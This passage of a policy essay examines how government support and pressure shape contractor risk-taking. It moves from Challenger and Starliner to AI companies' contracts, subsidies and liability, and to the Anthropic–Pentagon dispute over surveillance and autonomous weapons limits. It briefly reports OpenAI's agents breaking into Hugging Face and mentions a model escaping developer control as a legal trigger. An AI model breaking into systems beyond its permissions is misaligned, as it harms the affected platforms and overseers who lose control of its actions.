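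Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. The coldest earlier launch had been in January 1985, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had left jet-black soot behind one of the seals. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to close the gap in time. He compared it to sealing a crack with a brick instead of a sponge. On a conference call with NASA, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F. The company's booster manager said he could not go against that advice.

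NASA's booster managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center objected. George Hardy said that he was "appalled" but would not launch against the contractor's recommendation. Lawrence Mulloy argued that the shuttle had flown 24 times without a temperature limit for the joint, and that the proposed limit might delay the launch until April. The engineers' data were also mixed, because a launch at 75°F had left soot too.

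Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, said the company had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend the launch. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favour of it.

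The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views "in order to accommodate a major customer". Official inquiries rarely make a more direct finding about a company's motive. Hardy's remark strengthens the finding, because it means Thiokol could have stopped the launch by repeating its original recommendation against it.

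But no manager admitted to that motive. Mason testified that NASA's comments had made little difference to him, and that the managers had given weight to tests in which badly cut O-rings still sealed. Lund said that Thiokol normally had to prove a launch was safe, but that night he found himself trying to prove it was unsafe, and could not. A manager can make that mistake without thinking about contracts. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, a blog post by the consultancy Aerossurance, reports allegations that senior managers had a bid for a new booster contract in mind. It also says that nobody ever proved the rumours of political pressure on NASA itself.

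Thiokol's decision is better evidence about the effects of depending on a customer than about politics in particular, because a supplier might also give in to a large private customer. But Thiokol's customer was a government agency, and the favour it wanted was a launch on schedule, which is close to the exchange that the political-support hypothesis describes.

Thiokol's decision fits poorly with the theory's prediction that companies will be careful when their failures are immediate and public. The managers probably did not expect a failure, and the threat of a public disaster does little to restrain managers who no longer expect one. The joint had caused trouble for years without destroying a shuttle. In 1985 NASA formally restricted launches because of O-ring damage, but Mulloy waived the restriction for six flights in a row before Challenger's. The Rogers Commission found that NASA and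 Thiokol first failed to recognise the fault, then failed to fix it, and finally accepted it as a risk of flying.

### The launches nobody investigates

The commission could reconstruct one evening almost minute by minute because it could question everyone involved and had the company's charts and its faxed recommendation. Statistics on thousands of firms can show that risk rises with political ties, but not who changed his mind after which remark. Challenger is strong evidence that pressure from an official customer can lead a company's managers to overrule its engineers.

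An investigation of a single disaster doesn't show how often managers overrule engineers who object to a launch. Suppose that engineers at various contractors object to 200 launches over the years, that managers overrule them ten times, and that one of those ten launches ends in disaster. Investigators will write a long report on that launch, but they would write much the same report if managers had overruled the engineers all 200 times. In the 190 cases where managers listen, the launch is delayed and no commission investigates.

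NASA's managers also delayed Challenger's launch, calling it off on 27 January, the day before the accident, because of crosswinds. Evidently they were able to disappoint people when they recognised the danger.

### Keeping two ways into orbit

In February 2026 NASA released an investigation of the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule, in which nobody died. The capsule carried two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station in June 2024. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and the capsule could not move forward until the crew and controllers recovered four of them. NASA eventually sent Starliner home without a crew. The astronauts, who had expected to be away for one or two weeks, returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

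When the investigation came out, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the agency had let its aim of having two companies able to carry astronauts influence its engineering and operational decisions, especially during and just after the flight. The investigators interviewed 66 people and, according to The Space Review's *We failed them*, counted this aim among three root causes. The crew programme's culture of wanting both providers to succeed led it to accept more risk. The other two causes were NASA's hands-off approach early in the programme, which left it knowing too little about the capsule, and Boeing's poor systems engineering, which left the thrusters operating outside the conditions they were qualified for.

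The investigation found that the wish to preserve a programme affected decisions about risk, but the wish was mainly NASA's. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's uncrewed test flights, and NASA accepted the danger for the crewed flight without resolving the overheating problem. Witnesses said the programme's managers believed they could succeed only if Starliner launched. The government was protecting its supplier, and if Boeing's managers sensed this, they had less reason to fear that thruster problems would lose them NASA's support. That is closer to moral hazard than to courting favour.

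Boeing's own motives are harder to establish. Some of those interviewed thought that people at both Boeing and NASA presented the data too optimistically, and a few took this for lobbying. Some also felt that they had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Lund had described the same reversal forty years earlier. But none of the three root causes involves Boeing trying to please NASA, and there are simpler explanations. *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, a report by the agency's inspector general, blames overconfidence. NASA trusted Boeing because of its long experience, accepted unrealistic schedules, and did not use its right to see data from Boeing's flight simulator.

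In *NASA on Starliner*, Zimmerman blames Boeing, not NASA's light supervision, for the trouble. SpaceX's record gives him some support. Both companies won fixed-price contracts in the same 2014 competition, SpaceX for $2.6 billion and Boeing for $4.2 billion. SpaceX won approval to carry astronauts in 2020 and has since completed 12 crewed missions, while the inspector general does not expect Starliner to be approved before 2027. NASA wanted both companies to succeed, which cannot by itself explain why only Boeing built unreliable thrusters but may explain why NASA flew a crew on a spacecraft that used them.

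NASA had a sound safety reason for wanting two providers, because with only one it would have no other way to bring a crew home if a capsule failed. Wilmore and Williams returned in the other provider's spacecraft. Isaacman still defends the goal of having two providers, and says NASA will not put another crew on Starliner until engineers have found and fixed the causes of its failures.

NASA's managers also resisted the pressure in their most important decision. After weeks of meetings in which people shouted at one another, they chose not to bring the astronauts back in Starliner, although this embarrassed the programme they were trying to protect. Another thruster failed on the empty capsule's way down, leaving only one that could steer it in the same direction. The investigators found that if that one had also failed, any crew on board would have died.

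## What government support AI companies have and seek

NASA had power over Morton Thiokol and Boeing because it was a large customer, but the federal government is a small customer of the companies that build the most capable AI models. These include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. They have no charter like Fannie Mae's, and no law caps what they must pay after an accident, as the Price-Anderson Act does for reactor owners. But they need enormous amounts of electricity, land and computer chips, and officials affect how quickly the companies get them. Congress is also considering laws that would decide who may stop the companies from releasing a model.

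### Contracts, laboratories and land

In the summer of 2025, the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The department did not promise to spend the full amount, and it initially committed only about $2 million to OpenAI. Anthropic and the department had a dispute over the terms in early 2026. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also offered their products to federal agencies for a token $1, so they were plainly not seeking immediate revenue from those deals.

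Even if the department had paid each company the full $200 million within a year, it would have supplied only about 1 percent of OpenAI's revenue and 4 percent of Anthropic's. In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected the company to end the year with annualised revenue (current revenue projected over twelve months) above $20 billion. Anthropic put its own at more than $5 billion in August 2025. Both companies have grown fast since, so the same contracts would now supply a smaller share of their revenue.

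A company can walk away from a customer as large as the Department of Defense, though it may not want to. Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*. These decision-makers found the department an attractive customer despite its contracting rules, which Bowne considers one of the biggest obstacles to working with it.

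The federal government also offers AI companies access to its laboratories and land. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, directing the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI research. The next month the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and xAI. Working with the national laboratories is useful to these companies, but its monetary value is hard to estimate. The department has also offered some of its land for private data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models.

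### Tax breaks worth more than the contracts

The largest subsidies with known costs come from the states. Many exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, and the cost has grown far beyond what legislators expected. The table uses figures from *22 Cents on the Dollar*, published in the newsletter Tech Trenches.

| State | Cost of the tax break | What the state had expected or got back | What officials did in 2026 |
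|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | $3.3 billion over the next two-year budget | Expected $14.6 million over the 2014–15 budget | A majority of senators signed on to a bill to repeal it |
| Ohio | $1.57 billion in 2025 | Expected $136 million | The governor stopped considering new applications |
| Virginia | $811.5 million a year, 2021 to 2025 | Got back $179.4 million a year in taxes | The state kept the break but added a temporary tax on data centres' electricity |

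Together these come to roughly $4 billion a year, five times the combined ceilings of the four Pentagon contracts. The money goes to data centre operators, which are often not the AI companies themselves, and some of it would go to data centres that have little to do with AI. Much of it probably still reaches AI companies as cheaper computing.

Officials' second thoughts show that this support is exposed to political risk. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres in November 2026, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. In one exit poll, 56 percent said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

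### Faster permits

On 1 December 2026 the House passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act by 249 votes to 176 and sent it to Trump, who supported it. The bill would speed up environmental approval for energy and infrastructure projects, from wind farms to gas pipelines. It would also make data centres pay for the new power generation and transmission they need, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*.

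The sponsors of the BAAJA bill present it as both a help and a burden to data centres. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports an estimate from the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the bill's authors, that data centres could have to contribute about $55 billion towards transmission over a decade, some $35 billion more than under current policy.

Critics doubt that data centre developers will pay for the power lines built for them. In *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) point out that the bill does not make developers pay in advance. Utilities only have to get "reasonable financial assurances" that they can recover their costs from a data centre's owner or operator, which is often a shell company. If a utility builds a $1 billion power line for a data centre and the shell company goes bankrupt after paying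 $300 million, households and other customers might have to pay the remaining $700 million.

Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer call the bill a covert bailout, using the law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, which give a failing company cash or a guarantee, and covert ones, which help it through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competitors. But the bill also helps solar farms and oil companies, so "bailout" is too strong a word for most of it. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer's point about unpaid grid costs is better, because it identifies a loss that other people might bear. The big AI companies avoided public statements about the bill, according to Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026), so it is hard to tell how much they wanted it.

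### The guarantee OpenAI said it did not want

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal "backstop" could make it cheaper to finance AI infrastructure, much as the implicit government guarantee lowered Fannie Mae's borrowing costs. After an outcry, Friar said the word had made her point unclear. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He added that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories, which he considered a different matter.

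The retraction was clear, but OpenAI was still seeking government support. The previous month, it had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centres and their equipment.

OpenAI has since found a private guarantor. SoftBank's SB Energy is building it a campus at a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, will cover up to $105 billion of the rent and power payments there if OpenAI's side defaults, Tech Trenches reports. Nvidia, which supplies OpenAI, therefore bears part of the risk that Friar wanted the government to share. If Nvidia got into trouble too, Washington would have to consider both companies at once.

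### Shares for the public

In June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a proposed Public Wealth Fund, to which OpenAI would donate shares. Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, wanted to go further. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman was floating the idea that each leading AI company give US sovereign funds 5 percent of its equity (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). A source told Reuters that month that Anthropic had held no such talks with the administration. When TIME asked Trump in the autumn whether he would invest in the two companies, he said "I might".

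His model is the government's 2025 purchase of about 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, without a board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Unlike Intel, OpenAI would receive no cash for donated shares.

OpenAI has sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion, which would make a 5 percent government stake worth $70 billion, or 350 times the ceiling on its Pentagon contract. The other owners would break even if public ownership raised the company's value by about 5.3 percent, because their remaining 95 percent would then be worth as much as the whole company was before. Government goodwill could plausibly be worth that much to a company that needs so many government decisions. Giving away shares is in itself a safe way to win support, since it harms nobody outside the company. The danger comes later, because a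 government that owns part of an AI company gains when the company grows, and so has less reason to slow it down and more reason to save it.

### Liability, state law and the Accord

The US government has sent mixed signals about who should pay for harm caused by AI. Pringle (2026) reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the government would not be a "liability shield" for AI companies. On 12 November the White House urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer interpret this as protection for AI developers after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. The White House described the change as an update to ageing rules. Some Democrats want developers to face more liability, and one has drafted a bill to make it easier to sue them.

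AI companies also want one set of national rules instead of separate rules in each state. A draft bill that Anthropic shared with members of Congress would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), a Senate draft would also override state AI laws, but it would give companies a legal duty of care and let officials block unsafe models. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was reworking a third bill to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), expect AI to feature heavily in the next Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers.

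Overriding state law is a privilege only if it leaves a company with lighter duties than before. A strict federal rule that replaced weak state ones would burden companies more, though they might still prefer it to rules that differ from state to state. In late November, Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that House Republicans hoped to pass their own AI bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

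The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, gives the companies no money or legal protection. ("Super Intelligence" is the term Trump ordered federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence".) The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce those promises in court. The companies benefit politically, because they can point to the Accord when legislators propose something stricter, and because they have done the president a public favour by promising to be careful rather than by taking risks.

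### Why permission can matter more than sales

If officials imposed a three-month delay on a new AI model that would earn $8 billion a year, the company would lose $2 billion, ten times the ceiling of its Pentagon contract. As of early December 2026, no federal law clearly gave officials the power to delay a model's release, but the Senate draft and Anthropic's own draft would both create it, so companies already have a reason to care about who would hold it.

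Under Anthropic's draft, only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. It could act only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Other federal agencies would lose any power to suspend a model.

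Critics can fairly call that threshold high, but it would reduce the risk that officials use a safety power to reward friends. A company has more reason to court officials when they have wide discretion, as bank examiners do under the Community Reinvestment Act, than when a judge applies a written test.

The Commerce Department has wide discretion over which foreign buyers may have advanced chips. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China. By May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, according to Lau and colleagues. At an illustrative price of $25,000 a chip, those sales would total about $22 billion.

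In November 2026, Huang resigned over a personal scandal, and Nvidia's board said it did not intend to bring him back. Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors, who reinstated him 11 days after he left. Horowitz, in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, cites a Washington Post report that Pentagon officials had discussed using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to pressure the board. Senator Schumer never attempted moral suasion on this scale with Freddie Mac. Nvidia's directors gave way even though the company was not short of customers.

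AI companies' need for electricity gives many more officials this kind of influence. OpenAI's Ohio campus is to use about 4.25 gigawatts, as much as several large nuclear reactors produce. State regulators, governors and town councils can each hold up such a project, and some won their elections by promising to. Lobbying all of them is harder than lobbying one committee in Congress.

AI companies are therefore government-backed in a looser sense than Fannie Mae was. Every large factory needs permits, so needing them does not make a company dependent on the state. AI companies' position is closest to Fannie Mae's where officials can favour one firm over another, as with export licences, federal sites and shareholdings.

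### Would the government rescue them?

Trout argues that charity hazard could arise in the AI industry if advanced AI could do enough harm to force an emergency response, and if the industry seemed so important to the economy or national security that the government would prop it up afterwards. He thinks the first condition holds as long as nobody can rule out the catastrophes that experts warn of, such as an AI system helping a criminal build a biological weapon. In 2025 he thought the second was becoming more likely, because administrations of both parties had come to see the industry as critical. Trump's intervention at Nvidia has strengthened that case considerably.

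A government can rescue a company without paying its debts, by sending emergency teams to contain the damage, compensating the victims, or offering the company cheap loans and new contracts to help it recover. In each case the public bears costs that the company caused. But Trout's own brief look at the Deepwater Horizon oil spill suggests that such help can be modest. The companies relied on federal emergency services and funds, even if they later repaid the money.

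Trout also notes that a disaster may bring punishment instead of a rescue. After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima, regulators and the public turned against nuclear power, and Japan shut down nearly all of its reactors for several years. A company that expects such a backlash has little reason to count on a rescue. Trout concludes that the more likely a backlash is, the less charity hazard there should be.

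Protection and punishment can still happen together, because they can fall on different people. In 2008 the government protected Fannie Mae's bondholders and took control away from its shareholders. After an AI disaster, it might pay a company's lenders and suppliers but remove its managers. The managers would then have good reason to be careful, but the lenders would have little reason to check whether they were. July's break-in at Hugging Face has already led to some of both, with the White House moving to limit liability for hacks and Democrats planning to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

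### The case against a bailout

The public argument about bailouts is mostly about a market crash, not the accidents that concern Trout. AI companies and their suppliers have borrowed heavily and invested in one another. Horowitz cites the International Monetary Fund's count of 14 deals since 2023, involving about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt. The companies would need far more revenue than they have now to repay it all.

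Common Dreams' *We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself* describes a resolution that House progressives drafted in October 2026 but had not yet introduced. The draft says Congress "must refuse" extra funds or exceptional regulatory support to companies facing collapse because of AI losses, and should help the people harmed instead. Horowitz, a conservative, similarly argues that competition with China cannot justify a blank check for every company that has borrowed too much or misjudged demand.

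Their main argument is that if lenders expect a rescue, they charge too little interest, so the companies build too much. Debt can also make AI more dangerous, because a company that mainly fears going bankrupt from poor profits may skimp on safety, as in Evans and Gilpatric's model. Lending an AI company more than it can comfortably repay pushes it towards that position.

A later Congress can break a pledge not to rescue anyone, and Trout thinks governments cannot credibly commit to letting a critical industry fail. In a crash, legislators would hear from pension funds and laid-off workers as well as billionaires, and more people now have a stake. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and they lost more than 20 percent of their value within about a day, according to Common Dreams' *Not One Dollar*.

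Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, suspects that the AI companies are counting on this. He says that their liabilities are too large for any investor to bear, and that they are calling for government involvement to shift those liabilities. But TechRadar's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp reckons OpenAI will never IPO* points out that Karp sells software on the promise that customers can rely less on those companies. Neither Altman nor Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for nationalisation. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) notes that both want federal rules and that Altman also wants more state involvement.

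In its latest proposals, OpenAI asks for milder support. In November 2026 Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, published an essay modelled on the New Deal, the reforms of the 1930s. He suggested tax incentives for people who learn to use AI and new ways for workers to share in profits and ownership. According to Playtech's *OpenAI ar vrea să influențeze politicile pentru alegerile prezidențiale*, Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected that the plan would not require companies to share the wealth they gain from automation.

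### Charging for the guarantee

If governments will end up paying for an AI disaster anyway, they could charge developers in advance for that protection. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory programme in which developers of the largest models pay the government a risk-based fee for each training run, the computing process that creates a model. If experts put the chance of a $100 billion disaster from one run at 1 in 10,000, a fair fee would be $10 million. A developer that halved the risk would save $5 million.

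The risk is hard to estimate because developers know the most about it and have a reason to understate it. Trout would survey many experts, most of them independent, and reward answers that are more common than the respondents predicted. In theory, respondents do best by answering honestly if they expect most others to do so. The government could ignore a developer's own answers when it sets that developer's fee.

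The fees would pay for safety research through a matching formula that favours projects with many backers. If four developers each gave $1 million to the same project, it would receive another $12 million of public money, while a project with a single developer giving $4 million would receive none. This would encourage companies to fund research that they all need but none would pay for alone.

In his later article, Trout leans towards private insurance. He would require the leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally with a mutual insurer that they own together and that could inspect them all. He wrote the article while working for a company that sells AI insurance, though he says the company did not fund the research. He estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion, so the government would still face any losses above that. He acknowledges that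 even the government might be unable to pay for the very worst disasters.

Existing government programmes offer little precedent for pricing risk carefully. The federal programme that backs terrorism insurance charges essentially flat rates, and only after an attack. The old fees for nuclear operators depended on a plant's maximum output and ignored how safely the operator ran it. A fee for backing AI companies would be at least as hard to set, and the companies would have a strong incentive to lobby for a low one. A fee that is too low would be worse than a visible subsidy, because a company could cite it as proof that it had paid for its government support.

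## What AI companies have done under political pressure

Some of what officials want from AI companies is dangerous. Armed forces want help with choosing targets and sifting intelligence, but the same systems could get the wrong people killed or be used to monitor a whole population. Security agencies want models that find software flaws, but these models help attackers exploit flaws as well as helping defenders fix them. Health agencies want help with biology, but a model that can explain how a disease spreads could also help someone spread it.

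Biology provides only a mild example so far. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this. Nobody has suggested that it did so to win favour, and a public health agency presumably has good reasons to ask about germs. The military also asked for a model that seldom refuses, and a government can reasonably want one.

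### Two limits on military use

The CDC episode comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin describes a much bigger dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had special models called Claude Gov. The military's terms were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

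These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude Gov, and could not alter or shut down a model once the military had it.

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform. It told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put the "any lawful use" wording into all its AI contracts. The blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, called that wording highly unusual.

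Anthropic explained both limits in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). It thought that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger soldiers and civilians, and it argued that mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also told the department that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. For example, the law might let officials collect many individually harmless records, which AI could combine into a detailed file on each person in the country.

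The department's main argument was that a supplier should not decide how the military fights. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said that at a meeting in December Anthropic had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. Their alarm was understandable, because a commander whose base is under attack by dozens of drones should not have to call a supplier before letting a machine choose which to shoot down first. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, similarly argued that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

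Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one. Hegseth met him on 24 February and said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies that might sabotage military systems, and cut it off from the whole government and everyone affiliated with the military. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits, which would treat the company as essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

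Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote in *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make autonomous weapons more reliable, and that the department had not accepted.

The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within days the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies had begun cutting the company off. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also turned down a request to use Claude.

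### What Anthropic stood to lose

Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million over two years. But Hegseth's ban could have cut the company off from much of its computing power, because Amazon and Google, which supply it, are military contractors. Lin concluded that the government's actions threatened to cripple the company. In court, Anthropic presented evidence that customers might cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

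Hegseth had described most of this penalty three days before the deadline. Officials wanted the company to do something specific and dangerous and threatened its future, but it refused. Among the recorded cases involving AI companies, this one fits the political-support hypothesis worst.

Anthropic's conduct in the months before the refusal fits the hypothesis better. It had already accepted military uses that it denied to other customers, and it gave up most of the remaining limits during the talks. These concessions could also have been ordinary bargaining for a contract. But the terms Anthropic was willing to sign would have increased its exposure, at least on paper.

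Anthropic could expect neither profit nor official favour from refusing to give up the two limits, so sincere belief is the most natural explanation. It told the court that giving them up would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

Anthropic may have had less noble motives. It doubted that Hegseth had the legal power to impose the wider ban, so it may have expected the courts to reduce the penalty. It also sells to people who like its reputation for caution, and Michael accused it of using the negotiations for public relations. The Decoder reported that after OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon, users pushed the Claude app past ChatGPT to the top of Apple's App Store. But Anthropic could hardly have counted on that much publicity, and an app's popularity would not have replaced its computing suppliers.

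The penalty was smaller than threatened. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a value of almost $2 trillion, and a loss of $1 billion would be about 0.05 percent of that. Anthropic had so many other customers that it could bear the financial loss from refusing the Pentagon, whereas Fannie Mae could never have borne the loss from refusing Congress.

### Two courts and two motives

Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic, and each required a separate lawsuit. The courts reached opposite results.

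| | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law that Hegseth used | A defence procurement law of 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Winner | Anthropic, on most claims | The government, by two judges to one |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because the contract talks had failed |
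| Was Anthropic a risk? | The government had no real basis for saying so | Yes, because Anthropic trained the model and could in theory update it |

Lin decided that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for what it had said, which the First Amendment forbids. The decision relied heavily on what officials did after calling Anthropic a danger. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The government's case rested on a four-page memorandum, and its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

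The appeals court had refused in April to suspend the designation during the war with Iran, saying Anthropic faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". In September it found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's criticism and the designation. It also held that the 2018 law does not require the government to show that a company meant harm. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

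If Lin is right, officials punished the company for speaking out, and a rival could have kept their favour by quietly accepting or refusing the same terms. If the appeals court is right, officials punished it for declining a dangerous activity, and that kind of threat could push firms to take dangerous risks to keep political support. The court's decision also made the threat lawful. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), warns that the decision allows more aggressive action against contractors the government dislikes. Other AI suppliers now have a stronger reason to accept whatever terms the military offers.

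On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, contractors may have to report where they use Anthropic's products in government work, and stop using them if the department tells them to.

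On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that the company forbids using its models for battlefield management and weapons development. In Lin's account of the talks, Anthropic held out over only two uses, so Michael may have been describing its standard terms. He also said that the military no longer used Claude for "war activities", although it had used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed.

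### The terms that rivals accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement to work on the Pentagon's classified networks within hours of Anthropic's punishment. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes a clause that lets the department use the company's models "for all lawful purposes", which is nearly the same wording Anthropic had refused.

OpenAI says it kept equivalent limits by other means. Altman said it would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and OpenAI operates its own safety software there. OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that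 this arrangement protects the public better than Anthropic's original contract did.

OpenAI has a point, because Anthropic had no way of checking whether the military kept to its limits, while software that OpenAI runs itself could detect some violations. But the contract only bars the system from directing autonomous weapons on its own where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department writes that policy, so if it decided that a certain kind of drone no longer needed a human to approve each strike, the clause would no longer forbid OpenAI's model from directing that drone. The cloud-only rule might still prevent this, at least until the two sides renegotiated.

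Amodei told his staff in a memo that the safety measures in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater". After the memo leaked, he apologised for its tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei 2026) and said it did not reflect his considered views.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle 2026), an article in The Intercept, describes a contract document in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a custom model with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept obtained the document through a public records lawsuit. Another document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted this version of the contract. OpenAI says that this version was an early draft, that it rejected the wording and that the final contract leaves it out. A government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the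 confirmation a few hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI.

The document is good evidence of what the department asked for, but not of what OpenAI agreed to. The date of the signature still shows that OpenAI was already negotiating broader terms three weeks before Hegseth punished Anthropic. The punishment therefore cannot have prompted the talks, though it may have affected their outcome.

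Much less is known about Google and xAI. Both signed Pentagon contracts in July 2025 to build prototypes for the same purposes as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) lists uses from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced classified agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

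| Company | Military terms in 2026 | Limits described in public |
|---|---|---|
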